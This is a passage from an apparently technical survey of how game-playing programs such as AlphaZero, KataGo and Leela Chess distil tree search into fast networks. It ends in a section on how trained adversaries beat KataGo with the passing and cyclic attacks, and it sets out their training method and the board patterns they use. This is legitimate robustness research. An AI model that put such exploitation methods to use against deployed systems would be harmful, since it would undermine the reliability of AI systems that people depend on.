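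Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, point out that the search in expert iteration uses the apprentice's own policy to predict the opponent's moves. In ordinary self-play, the network therefore learns to answer the moves it would consider itself. When they gave the search a model of the actual opponent instead, the apprentice learned to play Connect Four better against fixed opponents.

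Many programs also test each new network before using it to generate games. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero's training games came from the best player of all previous rounds. A new KataGo network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. This kind of test can catch a general loss of strength, but a misjudgement that both networks share has little effect on the score.

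### Making the games more varied

Noise and random opening moves widen the range of positions in AlphaZero's self-play, but Trudeau and Bowling explain that random moves also weaken the play, so the value network learns the results of weaker play. Programs therefore limit random moves to the opening, which leaves later positions less explored. In Trudeau and Bowling's Connect Four experiments, AlphaZero drew its first ten moves at random, and the number of different positions it visited at each depth began to fall abruptly after move ten.

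Wu also had KataGo vary the board size, rules and komi of its games, and play 5% of them with handicap stones. In a full-size game, KataGo draws the first moves, about 14 on average, directly from the policy network. Another 5% of games branch off early into an unusual opening, where KataGo picks three to ten legal moves at random and plays the one the network rates highest.

KataGo also tries an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, usually drawn from the policy network and occasionally chosen completely at random. It searches the resulting position and adds it to the training data, so the network sees some examples of how to punish moves that the search would not normally play. A quarter of these branches continue for another move. Branches this short help with single mistakes, but they cannot reach positions that take dozens of strange moves to set up. Wu added these branches mainly to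 make KataGo useful for analysing amateur games, and expected them to have a limited effect on overall strength.

The amount of search varies too. A game provides a policy target for every searched position but only one result, so many quick games help train the value network. But training the policy network requires searches long enough to depart from the priors. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of its turns, at first with 600 visits and later with 1,000, and a fast search of 100 to 200 visits on the rest. Only the full searches become training examples. In a test of about two days' training, removing this mix of full and fast searches lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,242.

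Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo never resigns during self-play, so every recorded winner comes from a finished game. If its search gives the losing side less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, the program instead searches less and keeps fewer of the positions for training, down to one in ten. This saves computation on games that really are decided, but a position the program wrongly considers decided is also less likely to become a training example than one it considers close.

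### Choosing where games start

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit changes where training games start. Some begin from the empty board, and others begin from a position drawn at random from an archive of positions reached in earlier games or inside the search trees. Late positions then get as much exploration as openings, and the games are shorter. On a 9-by-9 Go board, Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games per training step as AlphaZero, which gave the value network more independent results to learn from.

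A third of the way through training, the four versions of Go-Exploit won between 75% and 80% of their games against AlphaZero. By the end, they won 64% to 67%. Their value estimates were also more accurate on positions from games that started on the empty board, although AlphaZero had trained only on such games. AlphaZero's mean squared error on these positions was 0.293, while Go-Exploit's ranged from 0.214 to 0.241.

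The network can learn little more from most positions in such an archive, so several researchers have tried to pick out the useful ones. Soemers and colleagues looked for positions where the apprentice and the expert disagreed. In 14 board games, training more often on positions with large disagreement helped slightly early on. Using a separate policy to steer games towards such positions made play worse on average. The best results came from a much simpler change, which gave less weight to positions from long games so that every game counted equally. The experiments were small, with simple linear policies and only 200 games of self-play per run.

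Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, compare the search's estimates with the result of the game instead. They define the regret of the position at move $t$ as

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i) - z\bigr)^2,$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it played at move $i$, $T$ is the last move and $z$ is the result. If the search rated a player's positions at 0.8 until the end and the player lost, the regret is about $(0.8+1)^2 = 3.24$. If the player won, it is 0.04.

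Positions that appeared only inside the search tree have no result of their own. The program therefore trains an extra output of the network to rank positions by regret, and after each game it considers adding the top-ranked position to a small buffer. It starts half of new games from positions in this buffer, strongly favoring those with high regret. As the program learns to handle a position, that position's regret falls and others replace it in the buffer.

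The method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points and Go-Exploit by 89 across 9-by-9 Go, 10-by-10 Othello and 11-by-11 Hex. The table gives win rates against other programs. For the last row, Tsai and colleagues continued training a strong network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth.

| Test | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit | Regret-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
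| 9-by-9 Go, against KataGo | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10-by-10 Othello, against a conventional search | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11-by-11 Hex, against MoHex | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |
| 9-by-9 Go from a strong network, against KataGo | 70.2% | 69.2% | 78.2% |

The last row matters most here because it shows that ordinary self-play had stopped improving a network that still had correctable errors. In one position in the 9-by-9 Go buffer, White could win only by creating a *seki*, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's stones and whoever tries first loses their own. The program won from this position 47% of the time at first and more than 90% after a few rounds of training. Its win rate in a second position with the same structure rose from 47% to 85%, so it had learned more than the answer to a single position.

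Regret reveals a misjudgement only if the game's result contradicts it. Suppose the program evaluates a doomed group as safe. If neither side finds the capture in a self-play game, the group's owner wins as expected, and the regret stays near 0.04. To find such an error, the program needs an opponent that can exploit the error, or someone must supply the positions directly, as KataGo's developers later did.

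### What the target leaves out

The search policy is a very short summary of a search. Anthony and colleagues note that the result of a 10,000-visit search fits in well under a kilobyte. In the three-move example from the previous section, the target gives B a probability of 0.80 and A only 0.15, but it omits the opponent's strong reply to A and the value of −0.6 that followed it. The network learns that A is bad in this position but has to learn why from other examples.

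The rest of the game usually doesn't show the network why A is worse, because the program plays B and the position after A never occurs. KataGo's branches provide examples of how to punish such moves in a small share of positions.

A low probability in the target can also mean either that the search refuted the move or that the move's prior was so low that the search hardly looked at it. Moves with no visits get a target of exactly zero, so training lowers their priors further and makes the next search even less likely to try them. Anthony and colleagues used a selection rule for Hex that visits every legal move at the root at least once, which they say is why their apprentice never completely disregards a move.

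KataGo changes the target to separate what the search explored from what it recommends. To give unlikely moves a fair trial, the program guarantees each root move that it has tried at least

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

visits, where $P(a)$ is the prior after adding noise and $N$ is the total so far. For a prior of 0.02 and 600 visits, that is about five. Most of these moves turn out to be bad, and the raw visit counts would teach the network to play them occasionally. After the search, KataGo therefore subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits from every move except the most visited one. It stops subtracting where the ordinary selection rule would have chosen the move anyway, and it drops moves left with a single visit. Without forced visits and this pruning, KataGo's rating in the two-day test was 1,276 instead of 1,329.

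Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict targets that help explain a game's result: the opponent's next move, the final score, and which player will own each point of the board at the end. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target locates the error there, which the result alone cannot do. Removing the ownership and score targets lowered the rating to 1,139, the largest drop of any feature in the test. Removing the prediction of the opponent's move lowered it to 1,255.

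In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) preserve some of the reasons for the search's choices in words. They trained search programs to play four small board games, including Connect Four, and ran 50 visits per move. A script turned each search into a short written explanation with the chosen move, at most one alternative and, where available, an opponent's reply. The script checked each line of play by replaying it under the rules. The researchers then trained language models on the explanations, and these models played new games without search.

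The experiments compared two ways of training. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the written explanations. In the second, it wrote its own answers, and a frozen teacher that could see the explanation indicated its preferred next words. This second method applies DAgger's principle to text by correcting the model on what it writes itself. A control experiment repeated the second method with moves from a simple rule-based player that did not search. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 15 unfamiliar games and six mathematics benchmarks.

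| Training | Games won | Legal moves | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 65.0% | 24.1 |
| Reproducing the explanations | 20% | 34.9% | 30.3 |
| Own answers, rule-based player | 35% | 70.1% | 33.9 |
| Own answers, search explanations | 45% | 75.1% | 36.6 |

Most of the improvement did not require a search. The rule-based player accounted for 20 of the 30 points gained in games and about 10 of the 12.5 in mathematics, and the search explanations added the rest. The game results come in steps of five points, so each model may have played only about 20 games. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, both sources of moves led to a 50% win rate. The choice of positions made a clearer difference for Qwen3-4B-Base. With the same search explanations, it won 45% of games after training on its own answers and 20% after training to reproduce the explanations.

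## How much of the search the fast network keeps

There are three ways to test whether a fast network is a faithful copy of the search it learned from. *Move agreement* is the share of positions in which the network and the search prefer the same move. *Playing strength* is the network's average result against ordinary opponents, usually given as an Elo rating. *Exploitability* is how often the network loses to an opponent that someone has trained to beat it. Agreement is an average over positions and strength is an average over opponents, but exploitability depends on the single worst opponent:

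$$\text{exploitability} = \max_{o}\; P(o \text{ beats the network}),$$

where $o$ ranges over all possible opponents. Any attacker that researchers actually train gives only a lower bound, because a better one may exist. A faithful copy should lose to such attackers no more often than the search does.

### When the tests disagree

Agreement rates look low even for good networks. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained small networks to predict Leela Chess Zero's searches, and the networks picked the search's move in 57% to 59% of positions. They could not have reached 100% because, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer*, Leela's self-play involves randomness and some positions have several best moves. As in Hex, picking a different good move lowers the agreement rate as much as a losing blunder does.

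A small difference in how often networks agree with the search they copy can go with a large difference in ability. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks to copy the engine Stockfish. A network that predicted Stockfish's chosen move agreed with it in 56.7% of test positions, and a network that predicted the value of each move agreed in 63.0%. On chess puzzles, which have one clearly winning line, the first network solved 65.7% and the second solved 83.3%.

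Networks with similar ratings can also differ in how well they solve puzzles. Leela's policy network and the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained were rated almost equally, at 2,292 and 2,299, but Leela's network failed 11.4% of 10,000 puzzles and theirs failed 4.6%.

The clearest example of equally strong programs differing in exploitability comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players build decks and then battle with cards they keep hidden from each other. The champion program, ByteRL, plays from a network alone. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) built a rival that samples possible hands and decks for the opponent, tries out complete turns, and uses a network to evaluate the results. One version scored 50.5% against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong. Rubin then trained an attacker against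 each program while keeping that program frozen. The attacker ended up winning 90.1% of its games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the search agent.

This comparison is loose. The version that played ByteRL sampled 64 possible worlds, while the version under attack sampled 16 and knew the attacker's deck list. When Rubin attacked a version that sampled 64 worlds, the attacker won 69.3%, so more search did not make the player more resistant. The result shows that players of similar strength can differ greatly in exploitability, but it doesn't measure how much of that difference distillation would cause, because ByteRL never learned from this search. KataGo's losses to trained adversaries, covered in the next section, allow a closer comparison because the same network plays with and without search.

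Rubin also found that closer imitation did not reliably produce more wins. Network size and training data together affected how well the networks predicted their teacher's moves. Four times as much data raised the win rate by about 8 points, but a network four times as large did no better. Search helped most. One network scored 26.8% against ByteRL on its own and 51.35% with search, over 10,000 games.

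### The gap in playing strength

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search at 3,055 Elo and the full program, at five seconds per move, at 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and was rated 3,144.

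For KataGo, Wang and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent figures from a chain of comparisons. They first assumed that ELF OpenGo, given its perfect record against professionals, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. That places it at 4,245 or higher on a rating scale for professionals. They then linked ELF OpenGo to KataGo through published results and their own games. In their own games, KataGo's newest network without search won 27 of 3,200 against an older KataGo network with 1,600 visits per move.

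The chain of comparisons gives KataGo a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. This figure could be well off, because every link assumes that rating differences add up across opponents. But a separate check gave a similar result. A slightly weaker KataGo network, playing without search on a public Go server, ranked alongside some of Europe's top 100 players. Searching with 8 visits per move adds about 325 points to the no-search rating, and 512 visits add about 1,762, which puts KataGo more than 600 points above the best human.

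Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways for the same chess program to choose a move. The first plays the policy network's top move. The second looks one move ahead, using the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, and picks the move that leads to the best one. The third runs a full tree search with 400 visits.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network, one move ahead | Tree search |
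|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| KataGo (Go, 512 visits) | 2,738 | – | 4,500 |
| AlphaZero (chess, 400 visits) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (400 visits) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Only the two chess rows share a rating scale, but the gap within each row is large. Leela's policy network would score about 4% against its own search. Chess gaps may look smaller than Go gaps partly because many chess games between strong players end in draws, which narrows rating differences.

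The value network plays better than the policy network in both chess programs, so the policy network lacks some of what the program has learned about a position. Choosing moves with the value network takes more compute, since the program must evaluate every legal move.

Better network designs have since raised Leela's no-search strength. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small groups of neighbouring squares. Leela moved to transformers, the design behind modern language models, in which each square can use information from any other square directly. Matovic (2024), in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the Leela team as saying that its transformer BT4 was nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than its best convolutional network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, choosing each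 move with a single run of its policy network, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100.

Monroe and colleagues measured a newer transformer at 2,374 using its policy and 2,466 using its value estimates, compared with 2,096 and 2,168 for a convolutional network of similar size. The transformer's policy was 278 points stronger without search, but when they put both networks into the full Leela engine, which does search, the transformer's advantage was just over 100 points. In chess, at least, a better network can provide some of the playing strength that used to come from search.

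### Exchanging training for search

If more training can replace search, it is useful to know how much training that takes. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes on Hex boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played each one against the others on its board size. Because MoHex plays these boards perfectly, Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each agent was.

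On the 9-by-9 board, Jones varied the search from one position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent keep the same rating with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. The exchange continued down to a search of a single position. At that rate, and with a network of fixed size, replacing a 512-position search with a single evaluation would take about

$$10^{\log 512/\log 15} \approx 200$$

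times as much training.

Jones had expected a unit of computation to achieve much less during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly equal rate. His explanation is that a search has to improve the decision in only one position, while training has to do so for every position the agent might meet. Training is done only once, so the exchange favours a fast network if it will play many games.

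The exchange rate between training and search applies to average strength. A well-trained network and a weaker one with more search can have the same rating but fail in different positions, just as the two chess networks with similar ratings failed very different numbers of puzzles.

### Copying a search that stays fixed

In self-play, the search changes whenever the network does, which makes it hard to tell how well the network has copied it. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this problem by copying a fixed engine, Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which would take about 8,864 days to compute one at a time. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, a network estimates the value of each legal move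 and picks the highest, without examining the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament against other programs, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data reached 2,711. With that gap, the network should score about 8% against Stockfish. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorisation cannot explain the network's success, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation "is still beyond reach".

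The same network earned a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs keep playing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If the last explanation is right, the human opponents were too weak to expose some of the network's errors.

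Some of the remaining gap came from the training targets and inputs. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded the value as 100%, regardless of how many moves the checkmate would take. In easily won positions, the network therefore rated several moves as equally good, and it could switch between plans without finishing the game. The network also received only the current position as input, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and lead to a draw.

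The researchers corrected these faults by hand. For draws, the program checked whether a move would trigger the repetition rule. For won positions, it used Stockfish to check that the top five moves were all winning and, if so, played Stockfish's choice. The program therefore still used a little search in its games, although not in its ordinary decisions.

Larger networks did better throughout, but with the total number of parameters held constant, adding layers stopped helping at about 16. Later work gained more from better design. Monroe and Chalmers trained a 240-million-parameter transformer on 500 million of Leela's self-play games, and its policy reached a rating of 2,347 with about a thirtieth as much computation per move as the 270-million-parameter network. They set their scale by that network's rating, so the two ratings are roughly comparable.

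Monroe and colleagues later reached 2,374 with less than a fiftieth of the computation. Their training games came from a version of Leela that searched 600 positions per move. In early experiments, switching the network inside that search between a transformer and a convolutional network made almost no difference. They concluded that the strength of the search matters far more to the copy than the kind of network guiding it.

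### Why the gap persists

In an AlphaZero-style program, the network could copy its search perfectly and still be much weaker than the program's current search. Suppose the network has a rating of $r$, search adds $g$ points, and training transfers a fraction $f$ of that gain. The new network has a rating of $r + fg$, which is $(1-f)g$ points below the search that trained it. But the program now uses the new network in its search, which raises the search's rating to $r + fg + g$, so the gap is $g$ again.

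By KataGo's figures, a network that fully absorbed a 512-visit search would gain about 1,762 points. A 512-visit search using that network would add about another 1,762.

This assumes that search helps strong and weak networks equally. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo networks of different strengths at many visit counts and found that all of them gained rating points at a similar rate as visits doubled. For one network, they estimated a gain of 834 points from 1,600 visits to 80,000, or about 150 points per doubling.

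The gap between a network's ratings with and without search therefore mostly measures how much search helps the current network, and is weak evidence of how faithfully the network copied earlier searches. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points is also larger because the five-second search in the test was about 12 times as long as the searches that supplied the training targets.

The result is different when a network is compared with the search that trained it. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that later networks could beat the slow searches from earlier rounds, but the searches also improve as the networks catch up with older ones. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, saw possible signs of this in Connect Four, where the training loss fell quickly, then levelled off and kept oscillating. They attribute this pattern to training the network on search targets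 that change with its own self-play.

A moving target explains at most part of the gap, because the copy of Stockfish also fell short of a target that never changed. A network does the same amount of computation for every position, while a search can follow one difficult line until it ends. The gap can close completely only when search can no longer improve on the network's play. On small Hex boards, Jones's best agents reached the level of perfect play.

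### Comparing both with perfect play

A network that faithfully copies a search also copies the search's mistakes. In solved games, researchers can measure those mistakes separately from errors in copying, because an exact solver gives the right answer in every position.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on Go endgames that a solver can split into small independent areas and solve completely. The hardest problems came from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White wins by half a point with perfect play, and often only one or two moves preserve the win. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network found a correct move, averaged over five runs.

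| Positions | Number | Network alone | Search, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, areas clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endings | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Variants of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, mostly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves. On the original problems, a network that copied the 100-visit search exactly would still be wrong about a quarter of the time. With only 22 problems, the improvement from search is three or four more correct answers.

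As Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo settled on a losing move even after more than 200,000 visits. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including the only winning one.

In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing move. It had rated the losing moves highly throughout, so further visits did not reliably distinguish them from the winning ones. The errors often involved long corridors of similar value, where KataGo chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. Playing against the solver with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from perfectly played endings.

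A short search can even replace a network's correct move with a wrong one. Husna and Müller describe earlier work by Haque and colleagues, who found examples of this in chess endgames with Leela's network.

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero on two games with exact solutions. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Kong and colleagues checked every move of 60 self-play games for each game and board size, then a small number of positions reached by random moves.

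| Game | Optimal moves in self-play | Games without an error | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9-by-10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10-by-11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |

The Connect Four solver prefers faster wins, so some of the errors there may be moves that still win but take longer. Errors in Chomp are unambiguous, because every move from a winning position either keeps the win or loses it. On square boards, AlphaZero found a winning move on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues examined. Square boards have an easy strategy, in which the player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, leaving two equal arms, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards have no comparable strategy, and AlphaZero usually went wrong on its first move.

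Zhou and Riis argued in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs can become champions, able to beat the opponents they meet, without becoming experts, able to find the right move in any position. They expected the difference to be greatest in games like Chomp, where both players have the same moves available and the winner depends on a pattern across the whole board. Riis later suggested showing the network several recent positions instead of one, but this did not help when Kong and colleagues tried it on rectangular Chomp boards.

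Adding the solver's answers to the training targets did help. The program then played all 60 games without an error on the 10-by-11 board, and 34 on the 9-by-10 board. In random positions on the larger board, it still missed 6 of 35. The network could evidently represent much better play than it had learned from search, so the search targets were a large part of the problem in Chomp. In Connect Four, the same change raised the share of optimal moves only to 84.9%, and all 60 games contained errors.

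### Look-ahead inside the network

A network might imitate search by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might learn to work out future moves itself. The training targets don't determine which it does, because they leave out the steps of the search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in a Leela policy network trained on the searches of an earlier Leela model. The network has separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, then tested whether the network represented the third move of the solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

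For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original run. If the preferred move changed, that square must have held information the network needed. Replacing the activations of the square where the third move would land, in one of the middle layers, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

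The researchers also found a part of the network that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a simple predictor to read the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

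These results show that training on a search's answers can produce some look-ahead inside the network, but not that the network runs a tree search. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, followed only one line of play in each, and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

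Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the same Leela network's final output step to each of its 15 layers, which shows the move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but chose a different one at the end. They collected 8,648 such puzzles, in all of which the network would play the rest of the solution correctly once someone had made the first move. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones.

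The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these cases, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its last layers had learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

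Sandmann and colleagues then ran the search that Leela uses to make its training targets. On these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these results would have taught the network the right answer, but such positions had most likely never come up in training. Distillation was therefore unfaithful on these rare positions, where the search finds the correct move and the network does not. Leela's value network also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

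With enough visits, the full engine finds these moves again. It needs more visits than it would with priors from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer gives the winning move too low a prior.

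## How weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Leela's search solved the chess puzzles that its network got wrong, so anyone who distrusted the network could search more. In Go, Wang and colleagues found positions in which both KataGo's network and its search fail. They did this by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat one version of KataGo, the *victim*.

### Training a player against one program

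The victim's weights stay frozen throughout, as they do in any finished program. The attackers may run the victim's network on any position and see its output, but they may not look at the weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the adversary plays against the victim instead of itself. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because the aim is to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

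The search changes too. At each position $s$ in its tree, the adversary's search continues with

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{the move with the largest } Q \text{ plus bonus} & \text{if the adversary is to move,} \\ \text{a random draw from } p_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if the victim is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's policy network. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best replies, so a plan that works only if the opponent overlooks an obvious capture looks worthless. If the replies come from the victim's network, and that network does overlook the capture, the same plan gets a high value and the search returns to it.

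Drawing replies this way models a victim that plays without search almost exactly, but it underestimates one that searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at every victim turn in the tree, which multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits. They used the faster version for training and for most of their tests, with 600 visits per move.

The adversary's network starts from random weights and is small, using about 1/48 as much computation per position as the largest KataGo victim network. A random player loses practically every game against KataGo, so the adversary learns very little from the results alone. KataGo's extra training targets help, since even a lost game shows which player ended up owning each point. The adversary also trains against a *curriculum* of increasingly strong victims, starting with an early KataGo network and moving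 to a later one whenever its win rate passes a threshold, initially 50%.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It eventually won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest, Wang and colleagues' name for KataGo's strongest reliably rated network at the time. Training took about 20 days on a single V100, a data-centre GPU, and used 0.13% of the computation that went into Latest.

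The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the rest, which KataGo otherwise controls. Most of those stones are dead by human standards, and KataGo could capture them if play went on. Instead, KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

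In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. In fact, KataGo was one pass away from losing by an average of about 86 points. The adversary's value network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, close to the actual 98.8%, so a network of this general kind can learn to evaluate the positions correctly.

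A small amount of search defeats this attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. When the adversary used the compute-intensive search that simulates KataGo's own search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32. This is probably because KataGo can reach the end of the game and see the actual score when it searches one move past its own pass.

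Wang and colleagues also hand-coded a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is provably its own. The passing adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule barely affects KataGo's general strength, since the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. But in a seki, where passing is often the right move, the rule forces KataGo to play and lose its own stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

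### Whether the scoring rules were to blame

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that people do not normally score games this way, and that KataGo would have won under human scoring. Many readers might also suspect that KataGo passed because its developers had trained it to follow human etiquette.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The network receives the current rules as input, and the rules used in the test were at least as common in training as any others. Wu estimated their share at a few percent, or as much as 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only slightly. KataGo has optional features that make it pass earlier when playing humans, but they were off.

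The passing attack does reveal little about KataGo's skill at the game people play, as the objection says. But the value network was still wrong, because it was almost certain of winning a game it was about to lose under rules it had been given. The objection also applies only to the first attack, since the second adversary wins by capturing stones, which are removed from the board under every version of the rules.

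### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure against the defended KataGo. The new curriculum began with eleven networks playing without search, from an early, weak one up to Latest. It then increased Latest's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, advancing each time the adversary won 75% of its games.

This took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation behind Latest. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched so heavily towards the end. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

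The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo forms the ring by surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones that looks dead. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The diagram shows a tiny version, with Black as the victim and White as the adversary. The outer white stones have plenty of liberties elsewhere.

```
W W W W W W W
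W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W a B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

The black ring and the white group inside it share their only liberty, the point marked *a*. If Black plays there first, Black captures the eight inner white stones, and the ring has enough room to make two eyes. If White plays there first, White fills the ring's last liberty and captures its sixteen stones. Whoever makes the capture gets all 25 points of the inner square, a difference of 50 points in the score. A player who thinks the ring is already safe has no reason to play at *a* and will play elsewhere for a point or two.

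### One game, move by move

In the games against KataGo, the ring is much larger and usually has several liberties left when its fate is decided. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the defended KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also have a large advantage from there. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. Any experienced player would call this group dead. Elsewhere, White mostly plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to Black.

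From move 74, White begins to use the apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, Black's stones in the top left form a ring around them, and White's other stones gradually surround the ring. Black is so far ahead elsewhere on the board that it can ignore many of these moves, and it does.

Until White's move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. According to Wang and colleagues, the saving move would be trivial for anyone who normally plays at KataGo's level, and even someone who has played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring cannot escape, and the remaining 109 moves do not affect who wins.

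KataGo detects the danger late. In most of these games, its predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In one game with 4,096 visits, the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually.

The adversary wins or loses by large margins. In the sample games in *Cyclic attack*, Wang and colleagues' online archive, it beat KataGo playing without search by 106.5 to 137.5 points. When it lost to stronger searches, the margin was 127.5 to 282.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the ring survives.

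The attack also needs a large enough board. When Wang and colleagues tested smaller boards, the adversary built rings and won games only on those 12 by 12 or larger.

### How much search helps

The main victim was Latest (b40c256-s11840935168). The table gives the adversary's win rate against it, with and without the rule about passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| Victim's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
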